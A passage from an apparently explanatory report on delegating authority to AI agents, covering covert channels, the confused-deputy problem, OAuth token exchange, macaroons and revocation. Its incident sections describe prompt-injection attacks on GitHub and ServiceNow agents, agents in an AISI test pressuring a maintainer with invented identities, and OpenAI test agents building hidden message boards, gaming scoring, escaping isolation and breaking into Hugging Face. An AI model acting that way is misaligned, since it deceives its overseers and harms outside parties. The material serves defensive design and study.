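Van Vleck preferred to inspect programs for hidden code before letting them run at a secret level. Proctor and Neumann thought this feasible only for small, stable systems that have no program able to create new code. Such inspection doesn't suit language models, whose behaviour can change with the text they read.

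### Counting the bits in an agent's permitted outputs

Separate machines don't prevent leaks through the summary that the firm wants to send. Proctor and Neumann observed that a system that automatically releases secret data can't be free of covert channels, because hidden code can embed other data in whatever the system releases. In Lampson's terms, the agent's email is a legitimate channel, like the bill.

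The firm can still limit how much fits. If an observer can tell apart N possible outputs, one output carries at most log₂ N bits:

| What the agent may choose | Options | Most it can carry |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 bit |
| Yes, no or no reply | 3 | 1.6 bits |
| The order of five attachments | 120 | 6.9 bits |
| The minute of sending, in an eight-hour day | 480 | 8.9 bits |
| One of 1,024 permitted recipients | 1,024 | 10 bits |

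The bits from independent choices add up, so an agent that chooses the order, the minute and the recipient can encode 25.8 bits in each email. Ten emails could carry a 256-bit key even if their text never varied. The observer would have to see all three choices, as someone with access to the mail server's records might. An outsider who controls one of the 1,024 addresses sees only the emails that arrive there.

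The wording can usually carry more hidden information than everything else. If a summary has 100 places where either of two phrases would do, it can carry 100 bits, and three such summaries could hold the key. The analyst could read every word of each summary and approve it without noticing anything odd.

The firm can apply Lampson's masking rule to the Orchard email. The conventional code that fixes the address can also sort the attachments alphabetically and send everything at five o'clock. The agent then controls only the wording. A fixed answer format would limit that too, but would make the summary somewhat less useful.

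Counting an agent's possible answers gives an upper limit on how much it can leak, whereas experiments give a lower limit, for the reason Gray gave about the VAX kernel. Asif and Amiri's experiments with chains of agents, for example, can't rule out that a more determined agent would leak more. The upper limit grows with each answer. An agent restricted to yes or no can reveal a 256-bit key in 256 answers, so the firm has to limit the total number of answers that might depend on the same secret.

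## What has gone wrong in real chains of delegated access?

Most real failures of delegated access have been much cruder than a covert channel. Usually a program did something its permissions allowed, and the harm came from the combination of several permissions. To find the fault in each case, one can ask who held which permission, which steps someone had authorised, which action or data flow no one had, and which control would have stopped it. Some of the cases below are researchers' demonstrations, which prove only that a failure is possible. In others, real people or companies lost data.

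### Android apps that lent out their permissions

Unix gives a program all of its user's access, while Android gave each app only the permissions that the user approved. But apps could also send one another requests, and an app that received one might carry it out with its own permissions. *Permission Re-Delegation* (Felt, Wang and colleagues, 2011) measured how common this form of the confused deputy problem might be.

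The study examined 872 apps: the 16 system apps supplied with Android 2.2, the 756 most popular free apps and the 100 most popular paid ones. It counted an app as at risk if the app had a significant permission and a component that could run in the background and accepted requests from any other app. 320 apps (37 per cent) met both conditions, including 11 of the 16 system apps.

An app at risk isn't necessarily vulnerable, because it might check who sent a request before acting on it. Felt and colleagues therefore searched the code of the system apps for paths from a public entry point to a protected function, and tested the paths they found. They built working attacks on 15 vulnerabilities in five of the apps. Their search tool missed some kinds of path, so the apps may have had more vulnerabilities. The attacks were demonstrations, and the Android team fixed several of the vulnerabilities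 after hearing about them.

One of the five was Settings, which had permission to turn Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and location tracking on and off. When the user authorised a change by pressing a button, one part of the app sent a message to another part, which made the change. But the second part accepted the same message from any app, so a game with no such permission could turn on location tracking without the user knowing.

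Settings could have checked the sender, but Felt and colleagues didn't want to rely on app developers, who suffer no harm themselves when their app lends out a permission. They changed the operating system instead. When a requester R sends a message to a deputy D, the system reduces D's permissions to those that both have:

new permissions of D = permissions of D ∩ permissions of R

If a game only has permission to use the internet, the Settings app can't change the location setting while acting for the game. The system starts a separate copy of Settings to handle the request, so the user's own copy keeps its permissions. If the request passes through several apps, each one narrows the permissions further. The prototype stopped every attack the researchers had found.

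Because the rule requires an app to hold every permission that its helpers use on its behalf, developers might request more permissions than their apps need directly. Felt and colleagues suggested that the system could instead ask the user to approve a temporary exception.

They also made an exception for replies. When an app requests information from another app, the reply doesn't reduce the first app's permissions, because otherwise a privileged app could hardly use an ordinary one. They considered attacks through replies uncommon. These attacks are the main danger for an AI agent, because under this rule it could read a prompt injection on a stranger's web page and keep all its permissions.

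### Facebook apps and the data of users' friends

The Android rule controls an app's actions, but not the data it has already read with permission. Facebook had this problem in the early 2010s, when an app could ask its users for data about their friends. The friends didn't have to install the app or agree to anything, although they could turn off this sharing in their settings.

In 2014 Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at the University of Cambridge, used this access for a personality quiz app that about 270,000 people installed. He passed data to the company behind Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm. Facebook estimated in 2018 that the firm might have received data on up to 87 million people, more than 300 for each person who installed the app. The disclosure is much more certain than any effect on votes.

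Users had permission to see their friends' profiles, and they approved the app's request. Facebook's software then supplied the data as designed. Nobody had authorised the transfer of that data to a political consultancy, and Facebook's terms for developers forbade it. But those terms were only a promise by the developer, and Facebook had no technical control over the data once it reached Kogan's computers.

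Attenuation wouldn't have helped, because the app's access to a friend's profile was already no wider than the user's own. The mistake was to treat permission to see a profile as permission to let others see it. Under the ownership labels that Myers and Liskov proposed in 1997, each friend would have owned their part of the data, and the user couldn't have added the app as a reader without that friend's authority.

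Facebook eventually adopted a similar rule. In April 2014, it announced that apps would no longer get data about a user's friends unless those friends also used the app. Existing apps had a year to comply, and Kogan's app collected its data before the deadline.

### Two demonstrations with AI agents

In May 2025 the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated a leak from an agent connected to GitHub, a website where programmers store code in repositories. Anyone can read a public repository and report a problem in it by posting an issue, but reading a private repository requires the owner's permission.

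In the demonstration, the owner had given the agent a credential that covered both public and private repositories. The researchers, acting as a stranger, posted an issue containing a prompt injection in the public repository. When the owner asked the agent to look at the open issues in that repository, it read the planted issue, fetched information from the private repositories and published that information in a proposed change to the public repository.

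| Step | Did the credential allow it? | Did the owner want it? |
|---|---|---|
| Read the public issues | Yes | Yes |
| Read the private repositories | Yes | Not for this task |
| Write to the public repository | Yes | Perhaps, but not with private data |

The three kinds of request GitHub received were all valid, so it had no reason to refuse them. Invariant Labs noted that the connecting software had no flaw to fix. The agent program asked for approval of each tool call by default, but many users allow all calls to avoid confirming each one.

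As one remedy, Invariant Labs suggested limiting an agent to one repository per session. An agent working on the public repository would then have nothing private to leak, even if it followed the planted instruction. The limit makes tasks that involve several repositories harder. Bell and LaPadula's star property would be less restrictive, because the agent could read private repositories in a session and would only be barred from writing to a public one while doing so.

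In November 2025 Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni described a related weakness in ServiceNow, a system that companies use to manage support requests and other internal work. ServiceNow put its agents in the same team by default, and they could find and call on one another. In Costello's demonstration, a user with few permissions left a prompt injection in a record. A more privileged user later asked an agent to work on that record. This agent had only limited tools, but it called on a second agent that could read and change other records.

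The more privileged user had authorised only the first agent's task. The second agent could accept work from the first, and both ran with the permissions of the user who had started the conversation. As a result, someone with few permissions could cause changes that only the more privileged user was allowed to make. ServiceNow replied that the agents were working as intended and clarified its documentation. Neither this case nor the GitHub one included evidence that anyone had been harmed.

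The Android rule would have stopped the ServiceNow attack if the system had used it to compare the two agents' tools, because the first agent couldn't change other records. Comparing the users' permissions wouldn't have helped, because the system treated the privileged user as the requester throughout. The chain of requests contained no information that someone else had written the text in the record. Costello's recommendations, which didn't depend on tracing the text, included putting agents with different duties in separate teams and requiring a person to approve the actions of powerful agents.

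### The theft of Drift's access tokens

Drift is an AI chat agent owned by Salesloft and used mainly by sales teams. Its customers connected it to their accounts at Salesforce, where many companies keep their sales and support records. Each customer gave Drift an access token, a piece of text that lets a program use an account without the password, so Drift held tokens for hundreds of companies.

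According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*, an intruder had access to Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June 2025. The intruder later got into Drift's cloud systems and took the tokens. Google's account of the attack, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), reports that the intruder used the tokens from about 8 to 18 August to export large amounts of data from Salesforce. The attack targeted more than 700 Drift customers, according to CyberScoop's *Security leaders at Okta and Zscaler share lessons from Salesloft Drift attacks*.

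The customers had authorised Drift, not the intruder, to read their records, but Salesforce accepted the tokens because they were valid. Larsen and colleagues found no flaw in Salesforce's core platform. The theft did not involve Drift's language model, and it could have happened to any service that stored so many tokens.

Okta and Zscaler are security companies that both used Drift, but only Okta restricted which network addresses could access its Salesforce account. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) reports that somebody tried to use a stolen token from an unapproved address and failed. Zscaler lost customers' contact details and the text of some support cases. It had stopped using Drift in July, but its token still worked because Zscaler planned to retire it only at the end of August. Salesforce warned Zscaler a week after the thefts had ended, too late for cancelling the token to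 help.

Okta sells identity software, so it has an interest in recommending such controls, but its explanation is convincing because the logs showed the refused requests. The restriction takes work to set up, and Okta notes that many online services don't offer it. It also wouldn't stop an intruder who could send requests through Drift's own systems. Zscaler would have been protected if it had canceled the token when it stopped using Drift.

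Narrower permissions would have reduced the damage even without either control. The intruder also had tokens for Drift's email connection, but these covered only the individual mailboxes that customers had connected. The Salesforce tokens gave far broader access, which let the intruder read customers' accounts, sales opportunities, user lists and support cases.

Customers may paste passwords and access tokens into support cases, and Larsen and colleagues concluded that the intruder was mainly looking for these. The network company Cloudflare searched its stolen data and found 104 tokens for its services. It saw no suspicious use of them and replaced them all. Permission to read a support case could therefore give someone authority over a different system, and that authority would not have appeared in a list of Drift's permissions.

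Salesloft later replaced its credentials and cut privileges inside Drift to the lowest level each function needed. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* reports that from late October 2025, attackers stole and reused tokens from Gainsight, another service that many companies had connected to Salesforce.

### Agents with open internet access

An agent can also go beyond what its operator intended when no attacker is involved. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, reported such a case in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test in which agents had to solve a security challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data, on a simulated network. AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models and found 19 actions against real people or organisations on the internet, across 10 of the runs.

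In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It invented several identities and used them to pressure the maintainer to accept the change, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, though some of the other actions had limited effects outside the test.

AISI had given the agents open internet access to download tools. It had also turned off the model developers' filters against dangerous activity to measure what the models could do. The agents were authorized to attack the simulated network and fetch software. Contacting strangers or changing their code was outside the task, but neither the network rules nor the agents' instructions prohibited it. The agents did not need to break out of their test environment to do these things, and none did.

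The run counts are a poor guide to how often this might happen elsewhere. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. But most of the actions came from one long effort by a single agent, and some later agents found and used accounts it had left behind, so the runs weren't independent. Some agents had also received faulty instructions that implied there was no solution within the rules. AISI notes that the instructions can't fully explain the behavior, because agents sometimes acted this way even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

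The obvious control is to allow connections only to the sites that host the tools. That isn't narrow enough for a site like GitHub, where programmers both download software and post messages. The rule would have to allow downloads and block posts. In this incident, a general security alarm detected unusual data leaving the system, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI has since begun building finer network controls for these tests, along with monitoring that can block an action as it happens.

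### A message board between isolated agents

A more damaging case began at OpenAI, where agents that were supposed to have no internet access found a way to communicate with each other. They were being trained or tested in separate environments, but many could install software from an internal package store. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the problem to 12 May 2026, when an agent that couldn't find a file it needed left a note in the store asking other agents for it.

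OpenAI had given the agents a shared credential for the store that let them write files as well as fetch them, and each agent could read what the others had written. OpenAI's technical report says that the agents built this first message board without exploiting any flaw. Later in May they exploited flaws to get from the store to the internet, and in June they exploited flaws to make themselves administrators of the store.

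The agents' activity crashed the store on 4 July. OpenAI blocked the route the agents had used to become administrators, withdrew the shared credential and rebuilt the store, which also erased the messages. It restarted its security tests on 7 July. By the next evening, agents had made a new message board by creating folders whose names contained the messages.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that creating these folders required only the minimal permissions needed to install packages. The store was not designed to keep its users' activity separate, and agents could see which packages others had fetched even before they began exchanging messages. The store was a storage channel of the kind Lampson had described, although many of the messages were in readable English.

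About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files over the next five days. Many had impossible tasks, which the test's designers hadn't intended. They looked for ways to deceive the automatic scoring system and shared what they learned. Some got back onto the internet through new flaws in the store. On 10 July an agent found 14 working credentials that users of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, had accidentally made public. It posted them on the message board.

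About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face that followed. According to OpenAI, agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. METR concluded that the agents' main aim was to find out how the scoring worked. Unlike the AISI case, this was a successful break-in at another company.

OpenAI had authorised the agents to attack a piece of test software and install packages, but not to communicate, use the internet or enter anyone else's systems. The owners of the Hugging Face accounts hadn't delegated anything to the agents either, since accidentally exposing a credential doesn't give whoever finds it permission to use it.

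The agents also treated one another's messages as authorisation. One agent stopped because it recognised that running code on Hugging Face's systems would be unauthorised. Another agent then told it in a message to go ahead, and it did. The second agent had no right to approve this, so its message delegated no permission. Some agents refused to take part, but that couldn't protect Hugging Face while hundreds of others continued.

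Several controls might have interrupted the chain. Giving each agent its own copy of the package store would have prevented the message board there. Monitoring could have stopped the attack at a later stage. OpenAI estimates that its current system for reading models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is probably too optimistic, because the company had improved its monitoring with knowledge of the incident. A warning also has to reach someone who acts on it. An OpenAI team had noticed the message board in late May, and on 27 June staff responding to an alarm connected the board to the tests but advised that there was no need to stop them.

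### Permission that was too wide, or isolation that failed?

One can tell these two faults apart by asking whether the action would have succeeded if every component had worked as intended. If so, the permission was too wide, and the remedy is to change the policy. If the action succeeded only because a component let through something it was supposed to block, isolation failed, and the remedy is to repair the component or put another barrier behind it.

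By this test, the AISI agents had too much permission. So did the GitHub agent and the ServiceNow agents, whose software did what it was built to do. The Drift theft involved both faults. The intruder first had to break into Salesloft's systems, but could then use most of the stolen tokens from anywhere. The OpenAI incident also has to be taken apart step by step:

| What the agents did | What made it possible | Fault |
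|---|---|---|
| Left notes for one another in May | The shared credential, used as issued | Permission too wide |
| Became administrators of the package store in June | A flaw in how the store renewed credentials | Isolation failed |
| Rebuilt the message board in July | Ordinary access for installing packages | Permission too wide |
| Reached the internet in May and July | Flaws in the store | Isolation failed |
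| Used other people's Hugging Face accounts | Valid credentials exposed in public | The account owners' security failed |
| Ran code on Hugging Face's servers | Flaws in Hugging Face's software | Hugging Face's isolation failed |

The two rows about messages are the least obvious. OpenAI meant the agents to be isolated, but they could message each other without breaking through any barrier. Permission to install packages seemed narrow, but because all the agents used the same store, it also let each one send messages to every other agent. A reviewer would have had to check both the permissions and the software to find this problem as well as the flaws that let agents reach the internet.

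OpenAI's repairs in early July show why the difference matters. OpenAI fixed the flaw it knew about and removed the shared credential, but the agents still shared a store. About a day after the tests restarted, they had built another message board in it. After the attack, OpenAI removed the store from that environment.

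## How can a person's authority be passed to an agent, and from it to others?

Most of Drift's stolen tokens worked for whoever held them, and the GitHub agent had one credential for everything. A safer credential would identify both the agent and the person it acts for, cover only the current task, and be useless if stolen.

### Whose name is on the request?

The simplest arrangement is for the agent to use the analyst's own password. The agent can then do everything the analyst can do, and the service's log names the analyst even if an injected instruction caused the action. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, 2020) defines *impersonation* as any arrangement in which a service can't distinguish one principal from another. An impersonating agent might hold a short-lived token that covers only some of the analyst's rights, which limits the damage it can do, but the log still attributes the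 agent's actions to the analyst.

The agent can instead have its own account, with permissions that an administrator chooses. This suits a nightly backup, which nobody in particular requests. But an agent that works for many people needs enough access for all their jobs. A junior employee might then get it to read records that only the firm's partners may see, which would make the agent a confused deputy.

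Jones uses the word *delegation* only for a third arrangement, in which the agent keeps its own identity and the service knows that the agent represents someone else.

| Credential | Name in the service's log | Widest access |
|---|---|---|
| The analyst's password | Analyst | Everything the analyst can do |
| The agent's own account | Agent | Everything the agent needs for all its users |
| A token that names both | Analyst and agent | What the analyst approved for this agent |

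*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) describes how to build the third arrangement from existing standards. The agent proves its identity with its own short-lived credential, and the user approves its access in a browser without giving the agent a password. The resulting token identifies both the agent and the user, and a service must consider both when deciding whether to allow a request. Kasselman and colleagues advise against fixed API keys, the long-lived strings that many programs use as passwords, because they don't identify the holder and are hard to replace.

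They also forbid giving the language model access to any credential. The runtime should add the token after the model has generated a tool call. A prompt injection then can't make the model reveal the token, although it can still make the model request a harmful action. The software that issues the tokens also has to record the user's approval, because a compromised agent could invent a click on "yes" in its own window.

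### The intersection rule

A token that names the analyst and the agent should give the agent only what the analyst, the agent and the task all allow:

effective permissions = analyst's permissions ∩ agent's permissions ∩ task's permissions

Suppose the planner in the Orchard job also works for the firm's partners, who keep private notes on each client. Four requests from the planner would have these results:

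| Request | Analyst may? | Planner may? | Task allows? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read Orchard's records | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allow |
| Read the partners' notes on Orchard | No | Yes | Yes | Refuse |
| Email the summary to Orchard | Yes | No | Yes | Refuse |
| Read Larch's records | Yes | Yes | No | Refuse |

Leaving out any of the three sets would let one of the refused requests through. With a chain of agents, the intersection has to include the permissions of every agent that passed the authority on. The planner doesn't have permission to send email, so it can't pass that permission to the mailer. The analyst has to grant it to the mailer directly, and the planner only tells the mailer when the summary is ready.

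Such a limit suits only what a program does for somebody else, as the statistics file in the Tymshare story showed. If the mailer also keeps a log of its own work, it should write to that log using its own account.

### OAuth tokens and scopes

OAuth is a widely used standard for giving a program limited access to an account. If the firm's record store used it, the planner would get access like this:

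1. The planner's runtime sends a request without a token. The record store refuses and replies with the scope that the request needs, such as `records:read`.
2. The runtime opens the analyst's browser at the authorisation server, which issues tokens for the record store.
3. The analyst logs in there and approves the scope.
4. The authorisation server sends back a temporary code, which the runtime trades for an access token.
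5. The runtime attaches the token to each later request, and the record store checks it.

A *scope* is a short name for a group of permissions, and each service defines what its scopes cover. If `records:read` covers every client, a token with that scope can't limit the planner to Orchard. The record store then needs either a separate scope for each client or a further check on each request.

Scopes can also combine to request more access than an agent needs. Jones points out that a request for several scopes at several services asks for every scope at every service. If an agent needs to read from the record store and write to the mail account, a single token request for *read* and *write* at both services asks for four permissions when the agent needs only two. Requesting a separate token for each service avoids this.

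### Exchanging one token for another

If the planner passed its own token to the summariser along with the work, the summariser would have all of the planner's access, and the record store couldn't tell the two agents apart. The token exchange standard, RFC 8693 (2020), lets an agent trade its token for a new one instead. The request can include one token for the person and another for the agent that will act. The authorisation server checks both and may issue a token that names both the person and the agent.

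Each further exchange can add the new agent to a nested record called `act`. If the planner passes work to the summariser, and the summariser passes some of it to a helper, the helper's token contains

```
sub: analyst
act: helper
     act: summariser
          act: planner
```

The outermost `act` identifies the current actor, and the most deeply nested one identifies the planner, which acted first. Under the standard, a service may base its decision only on the token's main contents and the current actor; earlier actors are "informational only". If the firm blocks the planner after finding that somebody has taken it over, a service that follows the standard will still accept the helper's token, even though it lists the planner as an earlier actor. The authorisation server therefore has to check the earlier actors when it issues each token.

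The standard also doesn't require the new token to be narrower than the old one. It recommends limited scopes and short lifetimes, but leaves the decision to the authorisation server. A token's `may_act` field can name the parties allowed to act for its subject, and the server can check this field before an exchange. The server should also authenticate whoever requests an exchange, because otherwise a thief could trade one stolen token for others.

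Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) note in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* that the standard has no common rules for preserving and checking the chain of actors across several exchanges. They propose six ways to do this, which differ in how much of the chain each service sees. The proposal is an early draft that will expire on 17 December 2026.

### Tokens tied to a service or a holder

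An ordinary OAuth token is a *bearer token*, which works for anyone who has it. An authorisation server can restrict it in two ways. An *audience-bound* token names the service that may accept it, so a dishonest calendar service that receives one can't use it to read the firm's mail. A *holder-bound* token is tied to a cryptographic key that its holder keeps secret. The holder can prove that it has the key when it opens a connection (mutual TLS) or by signing a short proof for each request (DPoP).

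Mutual TLS fails when a proxy between the agent and the service ends one connection and starts another, because the service can then check only the proxy's key. Kasselman and colleagues recommend signed requests when such a proxy is present.

Holder-bound tokens would have made the Drift theft harder, because the intruder would have needed Drift's key as well as the tokens. But an intruder inside Drift's systems might have been able to take the key too, or use it there.

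### The Model Context Protocol's current rules

Many agents connect to their tools through the Model Context Protocol, whose latest revision is dated 28 July 2026. The protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorisation optional, but a server that uses it must follow the current draft of OAuth 2.1. These rules apply to servers that an agent reaches over the web. Tools running on the user's machine get their credentials from their local settings.

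The strictest rules concern where a token may go. An agent's software must name the intended server whenever it requests a token, and the server must reject any token issued for another service. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires a server that calls another service to get a separate token for it and never forward the one it received. The agent's software must also record which authorisation server it contacted and, if the reply names an authorisation server, check that it is the same one. This prevents a malicious authorisation server from tricking the software into handing over a code or token issued by an honest one.

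The rules on scope are looser. The agent's software should request only the scopes it needs, which the server should specify. If the server doesn't, the software requests every scope on the server's published list, which is supposed to contain only basic scopes.

If the agent later needs more access, its software requests a new token with the old scopes plus the missing ones. For example, an agent that starts with `files:read` and then has to save one document gets a token for `files:read` and `files:write`, and usually keeps both scopes after the save. If it then reads a stranger's web page, a prompt injection on that page can use the write access too. The firm can prevent this by using a separate short-lived token for the save.

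Model Context Protocol describes an optional extension that lets a company's identity system connect users to approved servers at their first login, without asking them about each one. This moves approval from the user to the company and gives the company central control, but nobody then approves access for a particular task.

In practice, servers fall well short of the rules. *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) cites another research team's survey of 7,973 live servers, which found that more than 40 per cent offered their tools without any authentication. That team also tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one flaw in each.

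### Standards still in progress

No standards body has finished a standard for delegation to AI agents. The paper by Kasselman and colleagues, who include staff of AWS, OpenAI and Okta, began as a proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the OAuth standards. By September 2026 an IETF working group had adopted the proposal and replaced it with its own draft. Adoption means the group has agreed to develop the text, which may still change.

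NIST, the US standards agency, is at an earlier stage. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) proposed a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards apply to agents. The paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. The project's web page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still has a call for comments and does not yet have a draft project description.

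### Narrowing a token without asking the issuer

Token exchange requires a call to the authorisation server at every handover. With *macaroons*, a kind of token that Birgisson and others introduced in 2014, an agent can narrow its token without calling the server. Macaroons use HMAC, a keyed hash that turns a secret key and a piece of text into a short string. Nobody can feasibly produce the right string without the key, or work out the key from the string.

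Suppose the record store has a secret key K. It gives the planner a token with the text n, which grants access to the Orchard records, and the signature

s₀ = HMAC(K, n).

The planner wants the summariser to see only the folder of extracts. It adds the restriction c₁, "folder = extracts", and uses its own signature as the key for the next one:

s₁ = HMAC(s₀, c₁).

The planner sends n, c₁ and s₁ to the summariser, but not s₀. The summariser then starts a helper to check one document. It adds c₂, "document = market forecast", and computes

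s₂ = HMAC(s₁, c₂).

The helper receives n, c₁, c₂ and s₂. When it makes a request, the record store recomputes all three signatures, starting from K. If the last one matches s₂, the store checks that the request satisfies both restrictions.

The helper can't remove c₂, because it would then have to present s₁, which it never received and can't compute from s₂. For the same reason, it can't alter either restriction. It can add a third restriction, such as "document = any", but the store still enforces c₂. The store must refuse any token that contains a restriction it can't interpret, since ignoring the restriction would widen access.

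The disadvantage is that the record store isn't involved in the handovers. The signatures prove that nobody has removed a restriction, but not who added each one or who received the token. The planner doesn't have to add any restrictions. A macaroon is also a bearer token unless one of its restrictions names the holder. Every service that checks macaroons needs the secret key, so it could issue new ones. Biscuit, a later design, avoids this by using public-key signatures. The main tradeoff is therefore that macaroons can be narrowed offline, while token exchange lets an issuer record or refuse every handover.

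### Research designs and a gap analysis

Several research groups have adapted these methods to agents. South and others (2025), as described by Zhou and Zhang, propose using existing identity protocols to link each agent to its user and its permitted scopes. SAGA separates permission to contact an agent from permission for the requests that follow. That distinction would have helped in the ServiceNow case, where any agent in a team could find another and give it work. AIP uses signed credentials to tie delegated authority to particular tool calls, so an agent can't use permission for one call to make a different one.

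Dantuluri and Sundi asked how much of this protection agents have in practice. They assumed that an attacker completely controls the language model, and listed eight things a system must then do to keep the agent within its grant. Five of them appear below, with their ratings of four standards:

| Requirement | Token exchange | Macaroons | DPoP | Model Context Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace authority to a person's grant | Yes | Yes | No | Partly |
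| Only narrow it at each handover | Partly | Yes | No | No |
| Tie the token to its holder | No | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Use short-lived tokens | Yes | Partly | No | Yes |
| Decide outside the model | No | Yes | No | Partly |

The other three requirements are replacing keys, revoking access and keeping a complete log. The ratings are based on Dantuluri and Sundi's own reading of the specifications, and they rate the Model Context Protocol on these three twice, with conflicting results. But no standard they examined meets every requirement alone, so a firm has to combine several.

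They also examined three popular toolkits for building agents, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, and found that none met any of the eight requirements by default. They ran LangGraph with a script in place of the model, and it carried out tool calls beyond the agent's task. They only inspected the code of the other two. None of the toolkits is presented as an authorisation system, so developers have to add one.

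Dantuluri and Sundi then built a broker of about 160 lines of code that sits between the agents and their tools. At each handover, it issues a narrower, short-lived token tied to the receiving agent. In 2,000 simulated delegations, a compromised agent could take an average of 1.5 actions through the broker, compared with all 8,100 using a shared bearer token. Each check took about 2.6 microseconds, which is negligible compared with the time a language model needs.

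These numbers are better evidence of the broker's speed than of its safety. The figure of 1.5 only reflects how small the simulated tasks were. The broker also rejected 200,000 random or altered tokens, but random guesses aren't expected to defeat a keyed hash. Dantuluri and Sundi didn't test the broker with a real model or connect it to any of the toolkits. They also work for VotalAI, a company that sells a product of this kind. In one of their tests, a stolen token worked when it was presented with the victim's identity. They report that the broker blocks confused-deputy attacks, but it can only do this when the harmful action lies outside the agent's grant. An injected instruction could still make the mailer use its one permitted message to send Orchard the wrong text.

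### Two agents and one purchase

Narrowing each grant doesn't limit what several agents do in total. Suppose the analyst lets the planner buy one market report, and the planner lets two helpers buy one each. Neither helper's grant is wider than the planner's, and every token passes its check, but the firm may end up with two reports. A restriction in a macaroon has the same problem, because every copy of the token includes the same "one purchase" limit.

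The firm therefore needs a single counter for the analyst's original grant, kept by a component through which all purchases go. An ordinary counter isn't enough. If both helpers make requests at the same moment, the component might read "one left" for each of them before it subtracts anything, and approve both. It has to use *atomic reservation*, which means that it checks the counter and subtracts from it in one step that no other request can interrupt:

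1. A helper requests a purchase. If the counter is at least one, the component subtracts one and reserves the purchase. Otherwise it refuses.
2. The component sends the order to the shop with a unique number.
3. If the shop accepts the order, the reservation becomes final. If the shop refuses, the component adds one back to the counter.
4. If no reply comes, the component keeps the reservation and asks the shop what happened to that order number.

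The last step matters because the shop may have accepted the order even though its reply got lost. Returning the reservation at that point would allow a second purchase.

For an amount of money, the component approves a request only if

amount spent + amount reserved + new request ≤ limit.

If the helpers share a spending counter with a limit of £100, and £40 is spent and £35 reserved, a request for £30 would be refused because it would bring the total to £105. The planner could instead split the money in advance, giving each of two helpers £50. This needs no shared counter, but neither helper could buy a £60 report, even if the other had spent nothing.

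The counter has to belong to the original grant because, as Surapani and colleagues note, delegation can branch and merge again. If each branch had its own counter, an agent that received authority through two branches could use both allowances. Surapani and colleagues name limits on combined actions as one of the two main unsolved problems in the 89 sources they reviewed. Zhou and Zhang describe *Bounded Agents*, a system that tracks budgets and past actions across a session. Its guarantee assumes that the system decides on requests one at a time. Atomic reservation ensures this for each counter.

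A counter doesn't help when agents combine different permissions. Suppose one agent may add suppliers to the firm's payment list, and another may pay any supplier on the list up to £500. Together they can add a fake supplier and pay it without either exceeding its limits. The method in *Bounded Agents* can reject such a combination if somebody has prohibited it in advance. The firm therefore has to find the dangerous combinations first, for example by analysing a graph of who can do what.

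### Cancelling a grant

If the analyst cancels the Orchard job, the planner's token should stop working, and so should every token that came from it. Token exchange doesn't guarantee this. Jones explains that the new token isn't closely linked to the old one, so cancelling the old one may not affect the new one. Some systems pass cancellations on, but the standard doesn't require them to.

Short token lifetimes limit the problem without any cancellation message, provided that no token outlasts the one it came from. If each token lasts an hour and each agent exchanges its token just before it expires, three exchanges could extend the authority to almost four hours. The authorisation server can prevent this by making every new token expire no later than the old one.

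Faster cancellation requires a record of who delegated to whom. VERA, another design that Zhou and Zhang describe, stores this record as a graph and cancels individual delegations in it. Suppose the analyst and a manager both use the same translation agent, through different planners. When the analyst cancels, the translation agent should lose access to the analyst's documents but keep working for the manager. VERA keeps an agent's access as long as at least one independent path of valid grants leads to it. The services must also be notified of the change. Kasselman and colleagues propose that services receive security alerts and stop using saved decisions and tokens that are no longer valid.

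Even then, a request approved before the cancellation may be waiting in a queue. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) proposes a version number that goes up whenever an agent's authority changes. In one example, a trading agent's order is approved under version 41. Before the order leaves the queue, the agent's trading limit falls and the version becomes 42. The component that submits orders rejects the order because its version number is out of date, and the order then needs a new approval. The system rejected outdated orders in Shajari's tests, but only in a simulated market.

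The check works only if nothing can change between it and the action. If the mail server checks the version, pauses and then sends, the analyst might cancel during the pause. Where possible, the check and the action should be one indivisible step, as with the purchase counter.

Nothing can cancel an email that has already reached Orchard, and revoking an agent's permissions doesn't clear its context. The firm can hold each irreversible request for a few minutes before carrying it out, which gives the analyst time to cancel but delays every message.

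## How is the permission for one task decided and enforced?

A token can carry only limits somebody has already chosen. An agent receives its task as a sentence, which has to be translated into limits precise enough for ordinary software to check.

### From a sentence to a rule

Suppose the analyst types "send the client the summary". The rule for the mailer might be:

```
allow send_email when
    to           = the address in the firm's directory for Orchard
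    cc, bcc      = empty
    attachments  = none
    body         = the text the analyst approved
    sent so far  = 0
    time         < end of today
otherwise refuse
```

Only part of this comes from the sentence. "Send" identifies the tool, while the firm has to look up who "the client" is and which text "the summary" means. The analyst would expect the other limits but didn't type them.

If the analyst types the request before the summary exists, the rule can't include the summary's text yet. Allowing any text in the meantime would let the mailer send Orchard the firm's internal notes. The safe policy therefore starts by giving the mailer no permission to send anything, and adds the rule when the analyst approves the finished text.

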